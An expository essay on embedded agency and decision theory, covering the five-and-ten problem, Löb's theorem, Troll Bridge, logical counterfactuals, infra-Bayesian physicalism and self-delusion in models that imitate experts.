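### Representing a world from inside it

Ismael, in *The Open Universe*, extends her puzzle from predictions to all representation. She imagines people filling a computer with every fact they can, so that it can answer any question about the physical world. Someone then asks it, "Is the answer that is about to appear on your screen 'no'?" Whether "yes" or "no" appears, the answer is false. Another computer could answer the question correctly, and so could this one at any other time.

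She calls this interference. Leaving that one answer blank as a special case does not solve the problem, because other facts also depend on the answer. A camera may record the screen, and a person may read it and tell others, so the answer affects what is recorded and what is said. In a connected world, there is no general way to contain these effects.

Ismael distinguishes interference from ignorance and disturbance. When a wall blocks our view, we are ignorant of a fact about what is behind it. When we let air out of a tyre while measuring its pressure, we disturb a pressure that was definite beforehand. A published election forecast interferes when it changes how people vote, because it then helps to produce the result it is about.

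Interference can also make an answer true. If someone asks the computer what word is about to appear on its screen, any word it displays is correct. Ismael thinks decisions work like this. "I will decide to go for a walk" becomes true when I decide it, so evidence about my past gives me no reason to think I would be mistaken. My actual behaviour is less certain, because people don't always do what they decide. Similarly, a chess program can calculate a game between two other programs, even if one is its own copy, but when it tries to calculate its own game, it reaches a move that depends on the decision it is still making.

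Ismael concludes that the future is open to an agent, not merely unknown to it. Zhu objects that Ismael has no justification for inferring that the world is unstable from the instability of representations. Ismael replies that we can't fully separate representations from the world, because they are part of it and affect the rest of it. In Life, this reply supports a weaker conclusion than the one she draws. A machine's calculations help determine the later grid, so the machine can't leave them out when predicting it. But the starting grid still leads to only one history, which an onlooker can calculate.

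### Why self-reference is not enough

Huw Price agrees with much of this but thinks it describes something short of an agent. In *The practical arrow*, he borrows the invisible angels of Wim Wenders's film *Wings of Desire*. Each angel sits on the shoulder of a person in Berlin and tries to predict what that person will do. Suppose the predictions unsettle some of these people in ways the angels can't foresee. The angels then face interference, but they have no preferences about what happens and don't decide anything.

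Price then imagines a mind that stands in the same relation to its own body. It gathers information about itself, and its predictions disturb what it predicts, but it never uses that information to choose. He concludes that self-reference alone doesn't turn a spectator into an agent, because an agent must also be organised so that its decisions control what it does. Ismael largely agrees and says the disagreement is partly about words. She uses "agent" in a thin sense that covers even a rock, because some events are things the rock does, but she accepts that deliberation requires much more.

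Price's other objection is about consequences. Suppose that people who grew up in Berlin tend to choose a particular kind of doughnut. As Ramsey allowed, a woman's choice of that doughnut can be a sign of her past to somebody else, such as an angel. But it makes no sense for her to choose it in order to have had a Berlin childhood, even if she has forgotten where she grew up. Choosing it for that reason would break the usual connection between the doughnut and the childhood. She may be unsure which doughnut she will choose, but she can't work out from that uncertainty which connections would survive her choice.

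Ismael's account of consequences relies on entropy. Walking across a beach leaves footprints afterwards, not before, so an agent can expect its acts to leave traces in the future. Price replies that physics also gives us evidence about the past, as the doughnut shows, and that we still need to explain why an agent can't use those connections to affect the past. He explains this by the fact that agents deliberate before they act. When someone chooses a doughnut for a reason, the deliberation comes between their childhood and the choice and can break the link between them, but it can't break the choice's links with later events in the same way.

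Even an agent that only cares about later events has to decide what to hold fixed. In Kennaway's symmetrical grid, for example, a machine in one corner faces a copy of itself rotated by 180 degrees. Suppose each machine is still calculating whether to send a glider towards the other, and in fact neither will. If we edit one machine so that it sends a glider and leave the rest of the grid alone, one glider sets out. If we instead hold fixed that both machines run the same program on the same inputs, two set out. The machine is equally unsure what it will do in either case, but the agent-first account supports the second answer if the agent effectively runs on both machines.

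## When an agent's self-knowledge corrupts its counterfactuals

An agent that knows its own program can go wrong even when only one copy of it exists. The standard example is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write the agent, A, and its world, U, as two short programs:

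```
U():  if A() = 10, return 10
      if A() = 5, return 5

A():  for a limited time, search for proofs of sentences of the form
         "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y",
         where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10
      if the search finds a proof with x > y, return 5
      otherwise, return 10
```

Each program can refer to the other's code. If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5. We would expect it to take the $10, because the world pays whatever the agent takes, so the search should find no proof with x > y.

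The problem comes from the meaning of "if" in formal logic, where "if X then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. So if the agent takes the $5, every sentence that begins "if A() = 10" is true, including "if A() = 10 then U() = 0".

### Löb's theorem

The rest of the argument depends on a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P has a proof" in some formal system, such as Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers. We might expect a reliable system to prove □P → P for every sentence P, since whatever it proves is true. Löb showed that it can do so only for sentences it can prove anyway:

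if the system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

To see why, suppose the system proves □P → P, and take a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then P". (Gödel's methods allow us to build such sentences.)

1. If L has a proof, the system can also prove that L has a proof. Together these give P, so P has a proof too.
2. Since the system proves □P → P, it follows that if L has a proof, then P.
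3. That is just what L states, so we have proved L.
4. L therefore has a proof, and by step 2, P is true. The system can carry out all of these steps, so it proves P.

In the five-and-ten problem, let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof short enough for the agent's search to find.
2. The agent finds it, or finds another proof with x > y first, and returns 5.
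3. U then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. "A() = 10" is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. So if P has a proof, P is true. This argument uses only the code of A and U, and the agent's own system can reproduce it.
6. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

P is true because the agent takes the $5, which it does because it has proved P. The agent mistakenly reads the second half of P as a claim about what would happen if it took the $10. If we replaced A's output with 10 and left U's code alone, as in one of Pearl's interventions, U would return 10.

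Löb's original theorem allows proofs of any length, but this agent's search is limited. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states a bounded version due to Andrew Critch. Let φ[k] be a sentence about a number k, and let □ₖ mean "has a proof of at most k symbols". If the system proves □ₖφ[k] → φ[k] for all k above some threshold, then for all k above some further threshold, φ[k] has a proof of at most k symbols.

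The theorem does not give a practical estimate of how long an agent could search before it started taking the $5. For that, we would need to know how long the shortest proof of P can be, given a k-symbol proof of □P → P. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists this as an open problem.

The outcome also depends on A being designed to take the $5 if it finds a suitable proof and the $10 by default. Suppose A instead looks for any proof of what each action pays, shortest proofs first, and takes the better action. It then takes the $10, because U's code gives a very short proof that each bill pays its face value. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this result is fragile. If we replace U with a complicated program that pays the same amounts, the proof of the face values gets longer, but the Löbian proof, which they call "spurious", barely gets longer. The agent then finds the spurious proof first.

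### Uncertainty and exploration

A natural reply is that no real agent is certain of its own actions. Certainty would certainly cause trouble for an agent that uses conditional probabilities, since

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

is 0/0 for any action A that the agent is sure it won't take. A small chance of a hardware fault removes the zero, but the resulting probability can still be a bad guide. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that always takes the left path and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case other things would go wrong too.

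The same can happen with the two bills. Suppose there is one chance in a million that a cosmic ray makes the agent take the $10, and a damaged agent always loses the money. Given that it takes the $10, the agent expects to end up with nothing, so it takes the $5. It then takes the $10 only when it is damaged, and it loses the money each time, which confirms its expectation.

Another remedy, called epsilon-exploration, is to make the agent occasionally try each action at random. An agent that repeatedly chooses between the two bills will then learn that taking the $10 bill gets it $10. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as special and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. One way to ensure this is to have it take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do.

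Exploration repairs the repeated five-and-ten problem, but it can give the wrong answer when something else in the world predicts the agent. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A random theft may go well, because the interviewer can't foresee it or may forgive a single lapse, but an agent with a settled disposition to steal wouldn't get the job. So exploration measures the effect of stealing unpredictably, but the agent needs to know the effect of being a program that decides to steal.

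### Troll Bridge

Agents that rely on proofs can use a more direct safeguard called the chicken rule. If an agent proves that it won't take an action, it immediately takes that action. In the five-and-ten problem, suppose such an agent proved that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing. It can also prove from U's code that if it takes the $10, it gets $10. Both can be true only if it doesn't take the $10, so it has proved that it won't, and the chicken rule makes it take the $10. A proof of P now makes P false, so the Löbian argument fails.

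Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019), which rests on results by Sam Eisenstat, presents a problem for the chicken rule. An agent can cross a bridge or take a worse route through a stream. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. In the purely logical version, the troll blows it up if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic, the system the agent reasons in, is inconsistent. The agent gets a utility of 10 for crossing safely, −10 for being blown up, and 0 for taking the stream. It takes the action for which it can prove the highest utility.

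Let Q be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose the system proves Q, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent's program crosses only on a proof that crossing pays something better than −10. So the system has proved two different payoffs for crossing, which amounts to a proof that the agent doesn't cross.
3. The system can also check the program's run and prove that the agent does cross, so the system is inconsistent.
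4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if Q has a proof, Q is true. By Löb's theorem, Q has a proof, and the agent takes the stream.

Assuming that arithmetic is consistent, the bridge would have held. The agent behaves as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

Taking the stream is a reasonable choice for an agent that acts only on proofs. By Gödel's second theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so the agent can't prove that crossing is safe. This doesn't justify the same choice for an agent that weighs risks. In the probabilistic version, the agent compares expected payoffs, is certain of whatever it can prove, and follows the chicken rule, which makes it take any action to which it gives probability 0. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of this rule. If the agent had a proof that crossing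 yields −10, only the chicken rule could make it cross, and the troll would then blow up the bridge, so crossing would yield −10. Again by Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing yields −10. It refuses to cross however confident it is in its logic, even if it would lose only 0.000001 in an explosion.

Experience doesn't help either. Demski considers agents that use logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving those probabilities over time. In this version, the troll also punishes random exploration. Such an agent may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 on each trip, then find the Löbian proof and never cross again. A reinforcement learning program that doesn't reason about proofs can keep crossing if it starts out optimistic enough.

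One commenter thought the agent was sane to refuse. To cross, it would first have to prove that crossing is a good idea and therefore that its own logic is consistent, which only an inconsistent system can prove. Demski replied with the example of a chess player who sees a forced checkmate that begins by endangering the queen. The player would be silly to reason that only bad players endanger their queens, that a bad player would bungle the checkmate, and that the move is therefore a mistake.

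Under further questioning, Demski conceded that a dumb-looking move can be a good reason to expect more mistakes, and that the proof-based agent might be reasoning sensibly. But Demski's case against the probabilistic agent seems strong, because that agent has no independent reason to think crossing is dumb. It thinks so only because it has concluded that crossing ends badly, and it reached that conclusion by assuming it would cross only for a dumb reason.

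Another commenter suggested that the agent's conclusion is right for someone watching the agent. If we know its program and see it step onto the bridge, we should infer that its logic is broken and expect an explosion. But an agent that is still deciding needs to know what effect crossing would have. This is the same distinction we drew earlier between seeing that the corner of a block is dead and making it dead.

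*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* introduced an earlier version of the problem, without the troll. It was a counterexample to Garrabrant's conjecture that the lengths of proofs can be used to tell which consequences of an untaken action are genuine. Troll Bridge therefore tests not only the chicken rule but also repairs to the five-and-ten problem.

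### Supposing that a function had a different output

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed functional decision theory, in which an agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function. The agent considers what would happen if that function gave a different output, and chooses the output with the best results. If a predictor or a copy computes the same function, then its behaviour also changes in that counterfactual. This is why an applicant with the guard's program should not plan to steal, since the interviewer reads the same program.

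Supposing that A returns 10 when it in fact returns 5 is a logical counterfactual, because "A returns 10" is then as impossible as a false sum. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, argue that a decision theory for agents embedded in their worlds needs such suppositions. They discuss one approach that uses graphs and another that searches for proofs.

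The graph version handles the five-and-ten problem easily. We draw an arrow from A's output to U, set the output to 10 without changing U, and get a payoff of $10. But somebody has to draw the graph and include everything that depends on A's output. If we add "A returns 10" to a list of facts that still includes A's code, the list becomes contradictory, and anything follows from it, including a payoff of $0. An agent that searches for proofs needs some way to exclude that result, such as the chicken rule, which brings back the Troll Bridge problem.

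The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate the probability of an outcome under an impossible supposition. This gap is serious because their theory's recommendations depend on those probabilities. In five-and-ten we can fill the gap by inspection, since U mentions A by name, but we can't do the same in a world made of cells, where nothing is labelled "the output of A".

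### No fact about the untaken action

Jessica Taylor, the AI researcher who developed the agent-first account in the previous section, has described two ways to do without logical counterfactuals. One is counterfactual nonrealism, which holds that there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Before it acts, the agent is uncertain what it will do and can ask what would follow from each action. Once it has acted and worked out that its program could have done nothing else, every conditional statement about the other actions becomes trivially true and no longer useful.

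This explains well why deliberation feels open, but it doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem. The agent may become sure of its action before taking it, which makes the conditionals about the $10 trivially true too early. Taylor accepts that the view probably needs a chicken rule and that Troll Bridge is a problem for it.

Taylor also worries that nonrealism leaves outside observers unable to criticize an agent's choice. On that view, someone who has already calculated what A does has no live conditional about the $10, and so has no basis for calling A's choice a mistake. Yet the choice is plainly a mistake, and if A runs on a Life grid, we can show this by editing its output and running the rule. Nonrealism is therefore more plausible as an account of what an agent can use while deciding than of what is true of its world.

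### A different action means different source code

Taylor came to prefer an alternative based on the fact that one program can't implement two policies. Suppose a robot learns that its source code is A and then takes action X. Later it simulates A, finds that A always outputs X in that situation, and wants to know what would have happened if it had taken Y. Taylor answers that the robot would have had different code, say B, and would have seen B when it looked. This describes a possible world, because the robot could have had different code. The drawback is that the counterfactual involves backtracking, since the programmers would have had to write something else.

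In the five-and-ten problem, the agent's proof that it takes the $5 is about its actual code, A. To evaluate taking the $10, the agent supposes that it has some other code, to which the proof doesn't apply. If the rest of the world stays the same, taking the $10 yields $10, so the agent takes it without needing a chicken rule. The result in Troll Bridge is less clear because it depends on what the alternative code is. Taylor concedes that a troll could punish many ways of changing the code, such as adding a special case.

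Demski's main objection concerns the condition that the rest of the world stays the same. Suppose an agent has chosen between left and right many times, and left has always given a reward of 10 while right gives 5. The agent now considers going right. The most probable world in which its program goes right, despite all that experience, may be very unlike the real one. Perhaps programs like that get built in that world because going right usually gives 100. The agent would then go right for a reward that doesn't exist in its own world.

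Demski extends this to a series of alternative selves. The Nth one has a built-in exception that makes it go right if, after at least N turns, it has gone right at most 1/N of the time. If about one in ten of the worlds that contain such selves is far more rewarding than ours, then by about N = 10 the agent has probably come across one of these more rewarding worlds. Whenever the agent has gone left more than 90 per cent of the time, that exception makes going right look attractive again, so it can never learn to go left more than about 90 per cent of the time.

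Taylor replies that every account requires supposing something odd here. If a program built to maximise a payoff goes right when left is plainly better, there are three possible explanations: right really does maximise the payoff, the program maximises something else, or it isn't a maximiser. Logical counterfactuals rely on the first explanation, which Taylor thinks is the strangest. An agent that plans to go right on its hundredth turn should expect to learn that it doesn't have the code of a pure maximiser. Demski found the view more plausible after this exchange but still expected it to run into the problem.

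Taylor's reply shows that logical counterfactuals are strange too, but it doesn't remove the danger that the agent will chase imaginary rewards. Another participant made a more helpful suggestion, which was to suppose that the alternative code is exactly like A except that it returns Y in this one situation, and to keep everything else the same. Taylor accepted this as one version of the view. It keeps the payoff for going right at 5, but mainly by holding the rest of the world fixed rather than through the difference in source code. It also doesn't explain how the programmers came to write the exception.

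### Conditional probability taken as basic

Demski's own suggestion, in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), is to treat conditional probability as a basic quantity that the agent learns directly, instead of calculating P(B | A) from the ratio given earlier. Under the ratio definition, an agent that proves "if I cross, I get −10" must give probability 0 to crossing and getting 10, so its expected payoff from crossing has to be −10.

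We can think of the probability of B given A as the price of a bet that wins if A and B both happen, loses if A happens without B, and is refunded if A doesn't happen. If every actual crossing has been worth 10, an agent can keep betting that the next one will be too, even after it finds a proof that crossing is worth −10.

This blocks the Löbian argument. A proof of Q no longer guarantees that the agent will cross only for a dumb reason, because it may cross because of its bets. In that case the troll leaves the bridge alone and Q is false, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Step 2 of the original argument about the two bills fails in the same way. If the agent has learned that the $10 pays $10, a proof of P won't make it take the $5.

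Demski argues that anyone whose counterfactual expectations differ from their conditional ones will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. Letting the two differ freely would also get the agent across the bridge, but Demski instead wants them to agree in every situation that actually arises and be free to differ only inside a hypothetical argument.

The refund matters when something predicts the agent. In a small version of Newcomb's problem, one box holds $1 and a second holds $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take the second box alone. Compare two hypotheses about the payoffs, where p is the agent's probability of taking one box:

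| Hypothesis | Take one box | Take both | With p = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contents are already fixed | 10p | 1 + 10p | 5 and 6 |
| The contents match the choice | 10 | 1 | 10 and 1 |

The agent takes one box and gets $10. If it bets on counterfactuals, it must also decide what taking both boxes would have paid. An agent that mostly believes the contents are fixed decides on $11, and nothing it observes will correct this. The hypothesis that predicted $1 loses its bet, even though its predictions about actual payoffs have never been wrong. With conditional bets, the bet on taking both is refunded, so the better hypothesis isn't penalized and the agent can learn from it.

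The proposal has drawbacks. Most philosophers who reject the ratio as a definition still accept it whenever P(A) is above zero, but Demski would give it up even in those cases. With refunds, an agent that never takes the $10 also learns nothing about taking it, so the agent probably still needs a chicken rule or some exploration. Demski listed conditions that the bets should meet but hadn't constructed any bets that meet them.

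In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study the related problem of when an agent will preserve its own properties over time. Löb's theorem is an obstacle for agents that must prove that their successors' actions will be good. Following Stuart Armstrong, they note that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Troll Bridge shows that using probabilities doesn't remove every difficulty Löb's theorem creates. They also sketch positive results for several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that would have looked best in advance.

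### One region or every copy?

So far U has contained only one explicit reference to A. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an embedded agent is smaller than its world, so the world may contain other copies of it. Whether the agent controls one copy or all of them depends on where it draws the boundary around itself.

The two facing machines on Kennaway's symmetrical grid were copies of this kind. Suppose each can now take 5 points for itself or give 10 points to the other, and in fact both take. The scores then depend on whether we edit one machine or both:

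| Edit | Left machine's points | Right machine's points |
|---|---|---|
| None, so both take | 5 | 5 |
| The left machine gives | 0 | 15 |
| Both machines give | 10 | 10 |

This is a version of the twin prisoner's dilemma. When the counterfactual "if I acted differently" changes only the left region, the left machine loses 5 points by giving. When it changes both regions, each machine gains 5 points from giving.

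An engineer who wants to measure the left machine's effect on the grid should edit only that machine's region. But two deterministic machines in the same state with the same inputs can't act differently unless something interferes with one of them. An agent choosing among outcomes its own reasoning could produce should therefore compare the first and last rows. If the machines' inputs differ, the agent should vary the policy they share, which may still lead them to act differently.

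Some programs can cooperate without settling this question. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* describes a program that cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the other player will cooperate, and otherwise defects. The paper repeats a proof that, for large enough k, two copies of this program that can read each other's code both cooperate. The self-fulfilling reasoning that makes the five-and-ten agent choose badly helps these programs cooperate. But the result depends on the programs' design, and it doesn't establish which regions an arbitrary agent should count as itself.

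### What counts as a subprogram?

In the question post *Decisions with Non-Logical Counterfactuals*, the LessWrong user reavowed tried to avoid logical counterfactuals. The post begins by pointing out that the "I" in "what would happen if I took action a?" is ambiguous. It proposes finding the places where the world's program B calls the agent's program A, replacing A with a constant output there, and running the result.

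A critic replied that this is no improvement on proofs. In effect, "A() = 1 provably implies B() = 2" is equivalent to saying that some program C, provably equivalent to B, returns 2 when we replace every exact instance of A in it with 1. reavowed answered that if we may rewrite the world as any equivalent program, we can get any result we like. In the five-and-ten problem, where A returns 5, let U′ be a version of the world that always returns 5, and let

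C = U′() + x × (A() − 5)

As things are, the last term is zero, so C returns 5, just as U does. If we replace A with 10, C returns 5 + 5x, which is 10 if x = 1 and 0 if x = −1. The second rewriting reproduces the agent's spurious belief that the $10 pays nothing.

So reavowed restricted the replacement to parts of the original program that are provably equivalent to A, and did not allow rewriting the rest. If the program contains no such part, the replacement changes nothing. In the five-and-ten problem, the restricted replacement gives the correct payoff of $10.

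The critic then asked what counts as a subprogram if the world is a Life grid, and whether a definition in terms of cells would also cover programs running on computers built from those cells. reavowed agreed that the question is deep and did not claim to answer it, but replied that functional decision theory faces it too. An agent that asks what would happen if its function gave another output has to find every place where the grid computes that function.

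An exact copy of a machine is easy to recognise, even if it is rotated or runs a few steps late. It is harder to recognise a machine with a different layout that runs the same program, or a computer that simulates a Life grid with the machine inside it. To recognise these, we need a dictionary that translates cell states into program states. If we may choose a new dictionary for every step, even a block counts as running any program we like, because we can pair each step with the program's next state.

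We can exclude the block by requiring a single dictionary that also works when the input changes. If we edit the region's input cells, its output cells should change as the program specifies. A block can't meet this condition for any program whose output depends on its input. But we have to choose which inputs to try and how complicated a dictionary may be, and two people could choose differently.

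### Which computations does a world run?

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel ask whether the physical world would look different if a program's output were different, instead of looking for a piece of the world that resembles the program.

The agent starts with a set Γ of "computational universes", each of which assigns an output to every program under consideration. It also has a set Φ of possible physical states. A hypothesis Θ connects the two by allowing a set of joint probability distributions over Γ and Φ. When the agent evaluates a policy, it assumes the least favourable of these distributions. This is the central idea of infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Appel developed for agents that can't hold a complete description of their world.

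The main step is the bridge transform, which adds a third item, a set α of computational universes that are indistinguishable given the physical facts. If every universe in α gives a program the same output, the world is running that program. A distribution over all three items is allowed only if it passes a test. We switch from one computational universe to another in any way we like, then discard the cases that fall outside α. Θ must still permit whatever remains.

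The simplest case has one program that outputs 0 or 1. Suppose a particular cell will be live with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. The total variation distance between two distributions, d, is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event. Here it is 0.7. Kosoy and Appel prove that the probability that the program is not running can be at most

1 − d = 0.3

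If the cell is live exactly when the output is 1, then d = 1 and the program is certainly running. If the cell doesn't depend on the output, then d = 0 and the program may not be running. The transform can show that a program is running, but never that it isn't, because a closer look at the physical world could always reveal something that depends on the program.

The calculation requires the agent to be uncertain about the program's output without assigning it probabilities. Kosoy explains that with ordinary probabilities, the transform would imply that more or less every program is always running. If we already know that 2 + 2 is 4, for example, there is no other answer for the physical facts to rule out.

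To evaluate a policy, the agent keeps only the cases in which its own program acts as the policy prescribes. This requirement applies only when the agent's memories are real, meaning that the world has run its program at each earlier stage of the remembered history. The agent therefore isn't responsible for what a copy given false memories would do. Kosoy and Appel call this definition tentative.

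In the five-and-ten problem, a suitable hypothesis leaves the agent's output open and makes the payoff equal to it. If we keep only the cases in which the program returns 10, the payoff is 10, so the agent takes the $10. For the two machines on the grid, a suitable hypothesis makes both actions depend on the same program, so changing the program's output changes both regions, even if the machines have different hardware. The hard part is now choosing a hypothesis instead of finding subprograms, and the agent can at least use evidence to compare hypotheses.

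It is unclear what infra-Bayesianism implies for Troll Bridge. Demski argues that the problem arises only for agents that become certain of whatever they prove, and that infra-Bayesian agents don't have to become certain in this way. They may cross the bridge without showing us what was wrong with the Löbian argument. Kosoy suggested studying the case with an infra-Bayesian version of provability logic, but didn't know what the result would be.

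Kosoy and Appel also apply their approach to an agent that wants as many gliders as possible. Its goal concerns the computations that make up a history of Conway's Game of Life, wherever the world runs them, so gliders on a simulated grid would count too. Part of a history is real if the world runs Conway's rule on that part and on all the earlier cells that could have affected it. The agent assumes the best real part and the worst possible continuation outside it.

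Under this method of scoring, running more computations can never make things worse, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. The end of everything is therefore always the worst outcome, and adding a separate world full of suffering can never be bad. Most people's preferences don't fit this principle. Kosoy and Appel suggest that people may not be perfect physicalists, or that something may be wrong with the theory. Kosoy later called the principle the strongest objection to the theory.

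*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) aims to do without the principle. It keeps the computational universes. One of its example computations is the colour of a single square in the Game of Life a million steps after a 12-gigabyte starting position. It also gives a formal account of what it means for a world to carry out a computation, one that allows possibilities besides "instantiated" and "not instantiated".

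## What this means for AI agents that learn about their world

Most of the agents discussed so far could read the program of their world. An AI that learns has to infer from records what its actions would do, and those records often show someone else's actions.

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. An expert who can see through the doors always opens the one with the prize. We record which door the expert opened and what was behind it for thousands of rounds, and train a model to predict the records. Then we let the model choose a door itself.

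In every record the prize is behind the opened door. A model that has learned the records perfectly therefore gives probability 1 to finding the prize behind whichever door it picks. But the model can't see through doors, so the correct probability for its own pick is 1/2.

Let θ be the door with the prize and a the opened door. The two figures come from these sums over the two possible values of θ:

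P(prize | a) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ | a) = 1

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = 1/2

Only the last factor differs. If the expert opens door 1, we learn that the prize is there, but if the model opens it, neither we nor the model learn anything about the prize before looking.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) give this example in *Shaking the foundations*, using boxes and putting a frog in the losing one. They were studying whether a model trained to predict an expert's behaviour can be used to choose actions. They call the mistake a self-delusion and note that earlier papers had described it. The same mistake can affect language models, which generate text by predicting how a passage continues. In their made-up example, a restaurant's chatbot guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu, then treats its own sentence as evidence that they are. The customer corrects it, but it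 soon makes the same mistake again.

More records of the same kind would not help, because the right answer also depends on how the prize gets behind the door. If a host always waited for somebody to choose a door and then put the prize behind it, the records would look the same, and probability 1 would be correct for the model's choice too.

### When failure counts as success

A model that chooses repeatedly can see its own failures but may still not recover from them. Ortega and colleagues tested this with five slot machines. The best one pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert plays the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The model has to imitate the expert without knowing which machine is best.

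Suppose it starts with machine 3, which pays nothing. Bayes' rule gives these probabilities that machine 3 is the best:

| How the model treats its own choice | At the start | After choosing machine 3 | After the machine pays nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| As evidence | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| As an intervention | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

In the first row, the model assigns a higher probability to machine 3 being the best after the loss than it did at the start. The choice multiplies the odds of machine 3 against any other machine by six, because an expert would be six times as likely to choose machine 3 if it were the best than if another machine were. The loss divides those odds by only three.

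Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times, with twenty plays per run. When the model treated its choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. In one of those, it played the same bad machine 19 times and won five times. When it treated its choices as interventions, it tried more machines early on and was mostly playing the best one by the end of every run.

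The delusion disappears if the model can see whatever the expert saw, and it is small when observations soon reveal the hidden facts, as they do in many ordinary tasks. For other cases, Ortega and colleagues propose "counterfactual teaching". The model predicts what the expert would do and acts on that prediction, so it practises in situations that its own choices produced. The expert, who can see the hidden facts, reveals the action they would have taken, and training raises the probability the model gives to that action.

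This method requires an expert who is available during training. With recordings alone, it fails as soon as the model does something the recorded expert didn't do, because the recording doesn't show what would have happened next, and another recording may come from a round with different hidden facts. Ortega and colleagues left this case as an open problem.

In the five years since *Shaking the foundations*, later work has added a way to measure the delusion and an easier way to remove it. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) measures the delusion by how far the model's choices diverge from those of somebody who knows the hidden facts. For the two doors, this is log₂ (1 ÷ ½) = 1 bit. Further training on choices that suit what the model can observe removes the delusion. The paper argues for doing this last, because learning the rules of a game or the grammar of a language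 takes far more data than correcting the delusion.

### What a capable agent must have learned

The two-door model predicts the expert well but contains no information about the effects of its own actions. An agent that keeps choosing well when conditions change must have some causal knowledge of those effects, and we can sometimes infer that knowledge from its choices.

For example, suppose the prize is behind door 1 with some probability p above one half, which we don't know. An agent that does know p opens the likelier door. We tell it that we will move the prize to door 2 with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. The prize is then behind door 1 with probability (1 − q)p. We raise q until the agent switches to door 2, which happens when this probability falls to one half, so

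p = 1 / (2(1 − q))

If the agent switches at q = 3/8, then p is 0.8. If the agent's chance of winning may fall short of the best possible by up to δ, the agent can switch a little early or late, and our estimate lies between p/(1 + δ) and p/(1 − δ). For δ = 0.1, this range is 0.73 to 0.89.

An agent's choices can also reveal the direction of causation. Suppose a light always shines above the door with the prize, and we tell the agent that we have moved the light by hand. A competent agent follows the light if the light determines where the prize goes, and ignores it if the prize determines where the light goes.

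Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a general result of this kind. Their agent makes one decision, and its payoff depends on a network of variables. Somebody changes some of the variables, or draws a change at random from a mixture of changes, and tells the agent the change or the mixture. The agent must then choose well without further training. If it chooses optimally under every such mixture, its choices determine the arrows of the network and the probabilities of all the variables that affect the payoff. If it falls short of the optimal payoff by up to δ, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ while δ is small, and some weak arrows may stay hidden. Conversely, anyone with an accurate causal model can work out good choices for all these changes.

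The theorem holds for almost all decision problems. It can fail when a variable affects only the spread of the payoff and not its average, because changing that variable never changes the best choice. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the other variables that determine the payoff. This assumption fits a doctor judging how ill a patient is, but not a robot that moves objects. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to cases like the robot's, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs, but they don't prove that it does.

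### Agents that can meet many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose actions do change the world. Here, "world model" means an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Researchers also use the term for video generators, learned simulators and much else, according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026).

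The agent receives a goal and chooses actions to meet it. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, for every such goal. Writing P for the true probability and P̂ for the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy determines an estimate with

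|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Suppose that pulling a lever turns on a lamp with probability 0.75, and that the agent can always turn the lamp off and try again. We give the agent a goal, which it meets if it raises its left arm and the lamp then turns on at most k times in the next 20 pulls, or if it raises its right arm and the lamp then turns on more than k times.

For k = 14, the right arm is the best choice because the chance of more than 14 successes is 0.62. For k = 15, the left arm is best because the chance of at most 15 successes is 0.59. An optimal agent therefore switches arms at 15 successes out of 20, which gives us an estimate of 0.75 without our needing to see the lever pulled.

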